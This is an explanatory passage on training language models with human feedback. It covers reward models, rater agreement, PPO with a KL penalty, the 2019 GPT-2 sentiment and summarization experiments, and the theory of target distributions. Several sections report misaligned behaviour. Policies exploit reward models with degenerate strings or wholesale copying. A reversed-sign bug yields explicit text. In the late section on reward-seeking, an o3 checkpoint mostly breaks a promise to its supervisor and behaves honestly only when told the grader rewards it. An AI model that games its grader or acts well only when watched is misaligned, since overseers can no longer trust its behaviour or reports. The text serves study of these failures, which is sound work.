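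The network behind r is a copy of the reference model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Starting from a trained language model matters because a few thousand comparisons are too few to teach a network English. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Hugging Face's reproduction of the released code, explains that the network takes the excerpt and the continuation together as input, that the reward is its output at the last token, and that the new layer starts with small random weights. Ziegler and colleagues also tried using one network as both reward model and policy. However, the policy trained on two million continuations and the reward model on at most 60,000 comparisons, and they couldn't keep both good without overfitting the comparisons.

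They trained the reward model for one epoch, using each comparison once. With 5,000 comparisons in batches of eight, this takes 625 updates, during which the learning rate falls to zero. A network with 774 million parameters could easily memorize 5,000 choices, including the careless ones, if it were trained on them repeatedly.

They then normalized the rewards so that continuations from the reference model had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the raw rewards average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 2, the program multiplies each by 0.5 and subtracts 0.2, so a raw reward of 2.4 becomes 1.0. Without a fixed scale, the same β would give a strong KL penalty with one reward model and a weak one with another. Normalizing keeps the order of the continuations but changes the probabilities computed from their rewards, so these no longer directly predict how often raters will pick each text. In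 the example above, halving the rewards would lower the first continuation's probability from 0.53 to 0.38.

### How often raters agree

For 5% of the queries, five different raters each gave an answer. To measure agreement, two of the researchers also both answered the same 100 of these queries, all of which had continuations from the reference model.

| Who chose | Same choice, sentiment |
|---|---|
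| Random clicks | 25% |
| Two raters | 38% ± 2 |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% ± 5 |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 |

(The main text of the paper gives 38% as the agreement between researchers and raters, but the detailed table in its appendix assigns that figure to pairs of raters.)

A rough calculation shows how noisy these labels are. Suppose that each query has one favorite, that a rater picks it with probability p, and that the other three continuations share the remaining choices equally. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)²/3, which is 0.38 when p is about 0.56. Even a perfect reward model would then predict a rater's choice only 56% of the time. Its average loss would be about 1.17, not far below the 1.39 of a model that gives all four continuations equal probability. A loss like this in training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model has failed.

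The same calculation gives p = 0.78 for the researchers. If researchers and raters had the same favorites, they would agree with each other about 47% of the time, which is close to the measured 44%. For sentiment, then, the raters probably had the same favorites as the researchers but chose them less consistently. On summaries of Reddit posts, raters agreed with each other 46% of the time but with researchers only 38% of the time, whereas the calculation predicts about 52% if the two groups had the same favorites. This suggests that the raters shared a standard that the researchers did not, and they turned out to favor copied sentences.

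More labels can average out random errors, but they reinforce a shared bias. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a follow-up with two-way comparisons, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that taking the most common answer from three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, where chance is 50%. They still usually collected only one answer per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Noisy labels apparently still carry some information, since leaving out answers that raters had marked as less confident made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out less reliable raters' data didn't help.

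Even careful raters disagree on some comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions, a chat room and regular feedback, yet found that the researchers themselves agreed on only 73% of a set of comparisons. Agreement fell to about 65% when both samples came from the same tuned policy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of wrong labels in public datasets at anywhere from 1.4% to 47.8%. The top of that range may partly reflect the estimation method, since an error rate near 50% on two-way comparisons would mean the labels were little better than chance.

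Ziegler and colleagues thought that asking a less ambiguous question often helps more than averaging raters' answers. A summary can be accurate but repetitive, and two honest raters may weigh those qualities differently. Asking raters what is wrong with a summary could produce more agreement than asking which of four is best. Mood is simpler to compare, though raters still have to make a judgment call when a continuation has a cheerful constable delivering bad news.

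### Benchmark questions and hidden labels

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, recruited and checked the raters. It first taught the task to a few trusted people and had them answer a large number of queries. It used the queries on which several of them agreed as benchmark questions with known answers. Scale then mixed these into the ordinary queries it sent to freelancers, kept a running estimate of each person's reliability, and dropped people who did badly. The chance that a freelancer's next query was a benchmark question depended partly on how confident Scale was in that person.

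The check has two weaknesses. Questions on which trusted people agree are likely to be easier than average, so passing them doesn't prove that a rater judges close comparisons well. The benchmark continuations also all came from the reference model. At first they looked the same as ordinary queries, but once the policy had learned to write cheerful continuations, raters could recognize a query with four neutral ones as a test. A rater who noticed could answer the tests carefully and rush through the rest.

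The reward model is not trained on answers to benchmark questions or on answers from raters who fail them. A paper therefore reports fewer labels than people produced. In a short project, these unreported labels can easily outnumber the useful ones, which raises the cost, although several tasks can share the same vetted raters.

### Offline, online and batched collection

In *offline* collection, the simplest arrangement, raters judge only continuations from the reference model and finish before reinforcement learning begins. Its weakness is that the reward model is trained on one kind of text and then has to score another. If the reference model writes a cheerful continuation one time in five, many comparisons will be between a cheerful text and neutral ones. Later, when nearly everything the policy writes is cheerful, the reward model has to rank cheerful texts against each other, for which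 it has fewer training examples.

*Online* collection deals with this by sending raters fresh samples from the policy throughout training. Ziegler and colleagues set the number of labels they needed before the nth continuation as

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

where N₀ is the number collected before reinforcement learning, N is the final total, and two million is the number of continuations in the run. The formula front-loads the work: halfway through, raters have already supplied three quarters of the later labels. Training stops and waits if they fall behind. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times along the way, each time starting again from the reference model and using all the labels so far.

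Online data collection brought almost no improvement for the two story styles. Raters split 50–50 between the offline and online models for sentiment, and 48–52 for descriptiveness. For summaries, they preferred the online model about two thirds of the time, though differences between training runs could account for part of that preference.

Online collection was also hard to run. A bug in any part of the system stopped the whole process, and the researchers often had to switch to offline training to find it. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labels had to come back within about 30 minutes, which left little time to check them. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The offline labels came through the same hurried process because the researchers had expected to need online collection,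 so a slower project might get agreement above 38%.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" recommended collecting comparisons in batches, as a compromise between collecting them all before training and collecting them continuously during it. Raters compare a large batch of samples from the reference model, the reward model is trained on their judgments, and the policy is then trained with the reward model frozen. Raters next judge a batch from the new policy, and the cycle repeats. This keeps the comparisons reasonably close to the policy's current output, leaves days instead of minutes for quality control, and lets researchers fix one part without running the others. Stiennon and colleagues adopted this approach for summaries. In most batches, they also had raters compare a fixed model's summaries with human ones to check whether the raters' standards were shifting.

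Later experiments support retraining the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with small models and found that pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and the policy still slightly exploited errors in the reward model after the fourth.

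*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, makes the strongest recent case for returning to online collection. The team updated the policy and the reward model after every 64 choices and picked pairs of responses that the reward model was uncertain about. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their policy matched one trained offline on 200,000. But a larger reward model simulated the choices, so answers arrived immediately and no rater got tired, careless or used to happier text. The experiment shows how much labelling an online system could save, but it doesn't solve the problem of checking human raters quickly enough. That problem was a main reason Ziegler and colleagues gave up online collection.

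## Reinforcement learning on the learned reward and the sentiment experiments

Once the reward model is trained, an offline run needs no more input from human raters. Ziegler and colleagues generated two million continuations from the policy and updated it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), using the reward model's score minus the KL penalty as the reward.

### From a continuation to a reward

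The policy samples 24 tokens for each excerpt at a temperature of 0.7, and the program cuts them at a full stop, as it did for the raters. If there is no full stop between tokens 16 and 24, the program doesn't sample again but gives the continuation a fixed reward of −1 in place of the reward model's score. After normalization, −1 is one standard deviation below the reference model's average, so these continuations get the same reward as fairly negative ones.

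The reward that PPO works with is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score, as before. Say that the reward model gives 1.8 to a continuation in which the constable beams at Pearl, and that training has made this continuation about 160,000 times (e¹²) as likely as it was under the reference model. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, which leaves a reward of 1.2. A milder continuation might score 1.3, but if its log probability has risen by only 1 nat, it keeps 1.25 and so earns slightly more.

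The released code applies the penalty at every token and adds the reward model's score at the last token. Hugging Face illustrates this with the one-word excerpt "usually" and the continuation ", he would", which gets a score of 0.4. The last column below uses β = 0.15, the starting value in the code.

| Token | Log probability, reference model | Log probability, policy after one update | Difference | Reward |
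|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.32 | −3.65 | −0.33 | 0.050 |
| he | −5.00 | −5.04 | −0.04 | 0.006 |
| would | −3.87 | −3.23 | 0.64 | 0.400 − 0.095 = 0.305 |

The update has made "would" nearly twice as likely, which costs 0.095. The comma has become less likely and earns a small bonus. Individual tokens can earn bonuses like this, but averaged over everything the policy writes, the penalty can't be negative, because that average is β times the KL divergence. (Hugging Face prints the example without the minus sign in front of β, so anyone who copies it will reward the policy for moving away from the reference model.)

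### How PPO uses the reward

A single score for a whole continuation doesn't show how much each token contributed to it. PPO therefore needs a second output on the policy network, the *value function*, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The *advantage* is roughly the reward actually received after that point minus the prediction. If the value function predicts 0.4 after "The constable stood up and", and the finished continuation scores 1.2, the advantage is 0.8 and PPO makes the tokens that followed more likely.

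Later in training, the same continuation can have the opposite effect. Once most of the policy's text is cheerful, the value function may predict 1.5 at that point, so a reward of 1.2 gives an advantage of −0.3 and the tokens become less likely. A continuation now has to be more cheerful than the policy's average to become more likely.

PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. It compares each token's new probability with its probability at the time of sampling, and once the ratio has changed by more than 20% in the favored direction, that token stops contributing to the update. In the style experiments, the program sampled 1,024 continuations, made four passes over them with one update per pass, then discarded them and sampled new ones. Two million continuations make about 1,950 batches and 7,800 updates.

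Small differences in software can upset this balance. When Hugging Face rewrote the code for a different machine-learning library, it kept the same optimizer, Adam, and the same settings, but the new library's version of Adam took much larger steps early on. In the first two epochs, one token's probability rose by 81%, while no token's rose by more than 23% in the original code. The problem was worse with a larger model, and in one sentiment run the KL divergence spiked to 17.5 nats when the target was 6. After Hugging Face wrote its own version of the optimizer to match the original, its reward curves for both styles nearly coincided with OpenAI's. The project did not collect raters' verdicts again, so this comparison checks only the code.

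### Adjusting β toward a KL target

Runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences with the same β. This makes them hard to compare, because a policy that moves further from the reference model can usually earn a higher score. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with the problem by choosing a KL divergence in advance, 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness, and letting β vary:

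e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The clip function keeps e between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose that β is 0.05 in a sentiment run and the latest batch has a KL divergence of 13 nats. This is 30% over the 10-nat target, so e is clipped to 0.2 and β rises by 2% to 0.051. At 9 nats, e would be −0.1 and β would fall by 1% to 0.0495. Since β changes by at most 2% per batch, doubling it takes at least 35 batches. This limits the effect of noise in a single batch but still lets β adapt quickly relative to a run of 1,950 batches.

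According to Hugging Face, the published settings, unlike the paper's, use a target of 6 nats for both styles, so a sentiment model trained with them stays closer to the reference model than the one in the paper.

Hardly anyone uses such a controller now. In *Lecture 10* of an online course on training language models, Lambert says that the field has returned to a small fixed β, and that many recipes for reasoning models and agents use no KL penalty at all. The Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 were trained without one. When Lambert and his collaborators trained a model to work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

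Copying this when training a style would be a mistake. Those recipes mostly use rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests, and Lambert points out that such rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than learned reward models. The experiments with a simulated rater showed that a learned reward model, such as one for cheerfulness, needs protection against over-optimization.

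### A review classifier in place of raters

With human raters, researchers can't look up the true reward of a continuation, so it's hard to tell how much of a disappointing result is due to the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues therefore first built a version of the task in which they knew the true reward. They trained a small classifier to tell positive Amazon product reviews from negative ones, and defined the true reward as the classifier's log odds that a text is positive. Log odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, 2 means 88% and 8 means 99.97%. The simulated rater always chose the continuation with the highest log odds, so its choices were consistent.

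They then trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters using PPO, either with direct access to the classifier's score or with only a reward model fitted to a limited number of the simulated rater's choices. They aimed for a KL divergence of 8 nats and ran each setup with five random seeds. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the policy scored nearly as well as with direct access. Early in training, the learned reward sometimes led to faster progress than direct access, which Christiano and colleagues had also seen with robots and games.

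The human experiments needed only 5,000 choices by error-prone people, but they measured success differently. To match direct access here, the reward model has to follow the classifier's log odds all the way up as text becomes more extreme. In the human experiments, raters only had to prefer one model's text to another's. Those experiments also used a model six times as large, which had probably learned more about sentiment before it was trained on any comparisons. Alec Radford and colleagues had earlier found that a language model can learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples.

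Because the reward was known, the researchers could also estimate the best score any policy could reach at a given KL divergence. They sampled many continuations from the reference model and gave more weight to those with a high reward. After training on two million continuations, PPO was still well short of this optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. So the main experiments, which stopped at two million, probably produced less cheerful text than their KL divergence allowed.

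The policies' reward kept rising as the KL divergence grew, and the text became less natural. At large divergences, the researchers could no longer estimate the optimum because they would have had to sample too many continuations. A policy 20 nats from the reference model might write only the kind of text that the reference model produces once in 485 million (e²⁰) tries.

### What the policy writes without a penalty

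Ziegler and colleagues tested the extreme of this trade-off by removing the penalty and letting PPO maximize the classifier's score alone. The paper shows two samples for each of three excerpts: a woman thinking about the man she loves, a quarrel over what someone is wearing, and a conversation about an exploded aircraft. All six samples are the same string, which begins "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The policy had learned to produce one high-scoring sequence regardless of the excerpt. Its average score was about 8, which means the classifier gave the text a 99.97% probability of being positive.

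The classifier had been trained on real reviews, not on strings like these. Its score follows sentiment fairly well on text that people write, but its training did not determine its score on other text, and PPO found strings that happened to score high.

One might hope that asking for variety would be enough to prevent this. The researchers tried that too, by adding an *entropy bonus*, a reward for spreading probability over many different continuations. The strings then varied, with names such as Liam and Chloe among the adverbs, but they made no more sense and scored just as high. The KL penalty can be split into two parts that explain the difference:

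−β · log( π/ρ ) = −β · log π + β · log ρ

The term with π is an entropy bonus, which favors variety. The term with ρ favors text that has high probability under the reference model, and only this term keeps the policy writing English.

### The tests with human raters

For the main experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on books, and trained policies on different numbers of comparisons. To compare two models, they took 1,024 excerpts from books held back for testing and generated two continuations of each with each model. Three raters each picked the best of the four continuations, which were shown in random order. The model whose continuations got the most votes won the excerpt.

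| Comparison | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 comparisons, against the untuned model | 88% to 12% | 86% to 14% |
| 5,000 comparisons, against the model trained on the review classifier | 77% to 23% | not tested |
| 5,000 comparisons, against 20,000 comparisons | 48% to 52% | 47% to 53% |

"Untuned" here means the reference model.

Taking the majority vote of three raters exaggerates the lead somewhat. If all the excerpts were alike and the raters voted independently, the tuned model would win 88% of the excerpts even if each rater preferred it only 78% of the time, which is still a large effect for 5,000 human judgments.

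Four times as many comparisons made almost no difference, and neither did online collection. Below 5,000, the results are less clear. Ziegler and colleagues write in their results that performance declines with fewer than 5,000 comparisons, but conclude that 2,500 were enough for sentiment. The descriptiveness model trained on 2,500 did badly, which they put down to chance in the reinforcement learning. They could be right, but they didn't repeat the runs, and they left error bars off their charts because they couldn't estimate how much one run differs from another. Someone planning a similar project should budget for 5,000. (The paper's introduction also gives 86% instead of 88% for the comparison with the untuned model. The results table and OpenAI's announcement both have 88% for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness, so the introduction seems to give the descriptiveness figure.)

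The win over the classifier-trained model is the best argument for paying raters, since a classifier trained on existing reviews costs much less. The printed samples suggest why raters disliked the classifier-trained model's output. In one excerpt, a character rises calmly to her feet in a room with a man called Gunnar. The model continued, "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." In another sample, it wrote that it was "really impressed" by how a local politician had handled the board. Both sound like satisfied customers, with positive sentiment mixed with the style of reviews, a problem that also affects CTRL's star ratings. The test was not neutral, though, because the raters came from the same pool whose choices had trained the winning model.

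This applies to the 88% as well. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people who trained it. A high score shows that the policy learned to please those raters, but they may not have rewarded what the researchers wanted. The paper includes random samples so that readers can judge for themselves.

Seven of the tuned model's nine sentiment samples, three for each of three excerpts, mention a smile, compared with none of the untuned model's nine. In the descriptiveness samples, all nine from the tuned model mention a part of the body, such as eyes widening, fingers digging into flesh or a nose wrinkling in disapproval, compared with one of nine from the untuned model. Smiles and eyes are reasonable in a cheerful or vivid story, but the instructions for descriptiveness asked for what a scene looks, sounds or smells like, and these nine samples contain little scenery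 or weather. Eighteen samples are too few to measure variety, but they suggest that the policies learned narrow ways to satisfy the raters.

The tuned text also sometimes fits its context only loosely. In one excerpt, a man called Quinn complains that somebody has no backbone, then introduces a "great story" about the politician Paul Gibson. Instead of telling the story, the tuned model says that Gibson has a good sense of humor or is "a really cute guy". A descriptive continuation of a scene about a traveller named Ailia begins with "Kaya crouched low", though the excerpt has no Kaya. The KL penalty was supposed to keep the text on topic, but it seems to have worked only partly.

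### A reversed sign

One sentiment run went wrong overnight. While reorganizing the code, somebody had introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. By itself, this would usually have produced incoherent text, which is easy to notice. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the combined effect was that the policy looked for the *lowest* score from the reward model while still staying close to normal English. In effect, it was maximizing

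−r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The instructions had told raters to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, so the reward model gave them its lowest scores. The policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit continuations, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only after it had finished.

The usual checks don't detect this kind of failure. The text was fluent and the KL divergence was under control, so perplexity and the controller's readings would have looked normal. The rule against explicit text made the failure worse, because it had taught the reward model to recognize such text, and the reversed sign then rewarded the language model for producing it. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which any factory worker can pull to stop the line. A rater who kept seeing explicit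 continuations could then halt the run. An offline run has no raters watching, so somebody should at least read a few samples in the first hour.

### Summarizers that copy

In the summarization experiments, the code worked as intended, but the results were not what the researchers wanted. They trained the same GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 comparisons for each. Raters were supposed to choose useful, accurate summaries and mark down anything that did not appear in the source, but nobody told them to mark down copying.

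The paper calls the resulting policies "smart copiers". The table compares them with models fine-tuned on human-written summaries, with and without reinforcement learning afterwards. Two columns give the share of sentences copied whole from the source. For the other two, the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind for statements the source didn't support.

| Model | Copied, Reddit | Copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
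|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Fine-tuned on human summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Fine-tuned on human summaries, then reinforcement learning | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Copying is an easy way to be accurate. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged sentences into something false. The untuned model sometimes copied, which produced accurate summaries, and reinforcement learning made copying more common. On this account, the raters rewarded accuracy, as instructed, and the policy learned the easiest way to achieve it.

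Raters preferred the trained model's summaries, which were largely copied from the source text, to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. A program that copied the first three sentences of every text beat the human summaries by even more, and also beat the trained model. The researchers themselves found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the main point, though some were poor. One Reddit user summarized their own long post about a singer as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The researchers' explanation for the ratings is that checking for copied sentences is fast, so raters who want to work quickly can choose whichever summary is copied. Ratings were collected online, while the model trained, which left too little time to catch these raters.

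The fine-tuned model copied selectively. On Reddit, it began its summary with the first three words of the post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with something like "hi" or "okay". This doesn't prove that the reward model could recognize a useless opening, since the untuned model skipped such openings too.

Hugging Face had trouble reproducing the copying. Its summarization run was brittle, and although the reward went up, the policy overfitted in some other way, so the exact shortcut may depend on the run. Ziegler and colleagues had established that 60,000 comparisons can train a policy very effectively in a habit its designers never asked for. A project on mood or formality faces the same danger, though text with too many smiles does less harm than a summarizer that fails to summarize.

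### Models that act on what their grader rewards

GPT-2 became a copier because the copied sentences it wrote earned rewards and so became more frequent. This didn't require any notion of raters. Newer models have learned a good deal about how developers train and test them, so a model could also infer what its *grader*, the process that scores its output, is likely to reward, and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and measures how it changed during the training of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

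Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave identically whenever users and the grader favor the same output. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and style guides, in which OpenAI's automatic grader favors one way of building a list in Python and users favor another. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. Suppose the grader favors a particular construction in the first copy's documents. If the first copy uses it in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor.

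It is essential that the documents give the grader a preference that conflicts with someone else's. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models tended to assume that other parties shared it, so a change in style could have been an attempt to please any of them.

The team applied this method to four checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages) from a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three points of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew from early to late checkpoints. When neither party was the grader, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The gap in the grader's favor grew markedly on some tasks, but the evidence was mixed on others, including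 realistic programming exercises.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but can finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Promise broken when they say it rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
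| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it saw any documents, so the documents about finishing the task didn't teach it to break promises. The rate dropped to 9% once it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done at all costs. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify a report, gave a similar pattern. Good behavior that depends this much on the grader may disappear when the model expects no grading.

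The measurement has some independent support. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained two models to cheat on coding tests. In one, based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the gap in the grader's favor was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. A check with models trained to please a known party gave less clear results. The model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because gpt-oss-120b leaned that way from the start.

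The o3 run rewarded task results rather than raters' taste in stories, so it is only indirect evidence about training for an attribute. It suggests a current model trained on a reward for cheerfulness could learn to write cheerfully only when it expects to be scored on it. Testing the model only with prompts that resemble its training would miss this.

It is also unclear how general the effect is. In December 2026, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the increase. Olmo's training may have been too short or too different from o3's to produce it. Work on the causes is only beginning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

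## How the two target distributions are related

A training method's *target distribution* is the distribution over texts it would reach with unlimited data, a network that could represent any distribution, and an optimizer that never stopped early. The target distributions of control codes and reinforcement learning have the same form, even though the procedures look very different. Under three conditions, the two distributions are identical.

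Suppose that Pearl's visit to the police station can continue in only three ways.

| Continuation | Base probability | Chance that a reader calls it positive |
|---|---|---|
| Grim: the constable sends the visitors away | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Mild: he asks how he can help | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Cheerful: he beams at them | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The formulas below write x for a continuation and leave out the excerpt before it.

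### The target of code training

A code model learns to predict the texts that carry a code, so with perfect training it reproduces the distribution of those texts. If the code marks an attribute a, Bayes' rule gives

p(x|a) = p(x) · p(a|x) / p(a)

Here p(x) is how common a text is in the training data, p(a|x) is how often such a text has the label, and p(a) is the share of all texts that have it. The products p(x) · p(a|x) for the three continuations are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.18. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives probabilities of about 0.13, 0.39 and 0.47.

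The grim continuation still appears 13% of the time, because it was common to begin with and one reader in ten calls it positive. Conditioning reproduces the texts labelled positive in their natural proportions, without concentrating on the most positive ones.

Conditioning on an attribute a can't move the model very far. The ratio p(x|a)/p(x) never exceeds 1/p(a), so the KL divergence from the unconditioned model is at most ln(1/p(a)). For an attribute found in one text in a hundred, this is 4.6 nats. The sentiment runs with human raters used a target KL divergence of 10 nats.

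### The target of reinforcement learning

The quantity that PPO tries to maximize is the penalized reward, averaged over the policy's own texts:

J(π) = Σ π(x) · [ r(x) − β · ln( π(x)/ρ(x) ) ]

The best possible policy is

π\*(x) = ρ(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of ρ(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for the reward:

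r(x) = β · ln( π\*(x)/ρ(x) ) + β · ln Z

Substituting this into J cancels ρ and leaves

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π, π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from π\*. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*.

The two target distributions are the same when the reference model matches the training data (ρ = p), the reward is the log-probability of the attribute (r(x) = ln p(a|x)), and β is 1. Then exp(r(x)/β) equals p(a|x), so π\* is proportional to p(x) · p(a|x), as is the target of code training. Z equals p(a), which is 0.38 in the example.

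With these settings, the target distribution has J = ln 0.38, or −0.97. The untrained model has J = −1.38. A policy that always wrote the cheerful continuation, which is the most positive, would do worse than the untrained model, with J = −1.71.

### What β does

If the reward stays the same and β changes, the target becomes proportional to p(x) · p(a|x)^(1/β). At β = 0.5 the exponent is 2, as if two independent readers both had to call the text positive, and at β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, as if ten readers had to agree.

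| Setting | Grim | Mild | Cheerful | Average chance of being positive | KL from base, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| β = 1, same as the code model | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| β = 0.1 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.58 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.61 |

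Users of a code model can similarly adjust γ, the factor by which Fan and colleagues exaggerated the effect of a label. Applying it raises p(a|x) to the power γ, one token at a time, so γ = 2 has roughly the same effect as β = 0.5 here. Users can change γ for every request, whereas β is fixed once the policy has been trained.

### Penalized training as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that the formula for π\* explains why penalized training works. In Bayesian inference, a *prior* gives the probability of each possibility before some evidence arrives, and a *posterior* gives it afterwards. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence, and π\* is the posterior. Training then amounts to variational inference, which finds the closest match to a posterior among the distributions a network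 can represent.

Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or shares it among texts that tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse is a separate problem from a faulty reward. Even if the reward captured human taste perfectly and the optimizer tried every possible text, the policy would still produce the same text every time. The repeated string of adverbs from the 2019 run without a penalty had both causes, because the classifier scored it too highly and nothing in the objective favored variety.

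According to the paper, a full distribution is useful even for summaries and translations, where the user may need only one answer, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because the single most probable output is often poor. The case for a full distribution is stronger for stories, since variety is part of what the user wants.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons against thinking of this as reward maximization. Maximizing reward without a KL penalty makes models degenerate, and generative distributional control, which approaches a target distribution without maximizing a reward, works about as well as penalized reinforcement learning. The first reason is weaker now, since many reasoning models are trained without a penalty, though mostly on tasks where one right answer is enough. They also concede that their account gives little guidance on how to choose β.

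This relation helps diagnose repetitive output. If a tuned model keeps writing about the same smiling constable, either the target distribution is too narrow, because β is too small or the reward too steep, or the optimizer has failed to reach a suitable target. More training would help only in the second case.

Newer work gives less reason to expect the penalty to preserve variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that under common settings the target itself concentrates on few outputs, as it does at β = 0.1 in the table. Giving two endings the same reward doesn't make them equally likely, because the formula keeps them in the proportion that the reference model gave them. An ending that was a hundred times rarer than the other stays a hundred times rarer at any β.

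*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to averaging the reward over the policy's own output. The KL penalty counteracts the collapse but doesn't remove this cause. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that each outcome's probability becomes proportional to its reward. If the reward were the chance of being positive, the three continuations would get probabilities of about 7%, 33% and 60%.

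### Treating fine-tuning as conditioning

If the targets match, we could think of a tuned model as the original model with an invisible control code. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines this idea because of its implications for safety. It treats a pretrained model as a predictor and a prompt as a condition, so the model predicts what comes next given that the prompt's text exists. Reinforcement learning could supply conditions that are hard to express as a prompt, such as "some text that readers would call positive".

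Hubinger and colleagues' *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* is that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces the pretrained predictor under some condition. If so, developers can reason about a tuned model by asking what kind of text would meet the condition, and can choose rewards that correspond to safe conditions. If not, the model might be an agent that pursues reward, and choosing a different condition would not stop it. Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. The formula for π\* doesn't settle it, because the formula describes the limit of training and not the networks that people actually get. Korbak (2024) also makes this point in *Aligning language models with human preferences*.

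One difficulty is that a reward fits more than one condition. A reward for helpfulness fits text by a helpful AI and text by an AI that is pretending to be helpful. A reward for cheerful stories fits both "this is a happy scene" and "this author wants to please the raters". The two conditions may score equally well in training but lead to different text later. Labels from a source, such as five stars on a review, are also ambiguous, but people can at least read the texts that carry them.

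A prompt or control code puts the condition in the input, while reinforcement learning has to build it into the parameters. A complicated condition might be harder to build in than a simple goal plus the ability to work out what earns reward. Training might also start with a model that predicts a helpful character and then strip away everything except the character's ability to pursue goals. These arguments about what could happen are not based on experiments. As a precaution, Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding a KL penalty or mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning, so that the model has to remain a good predictor.

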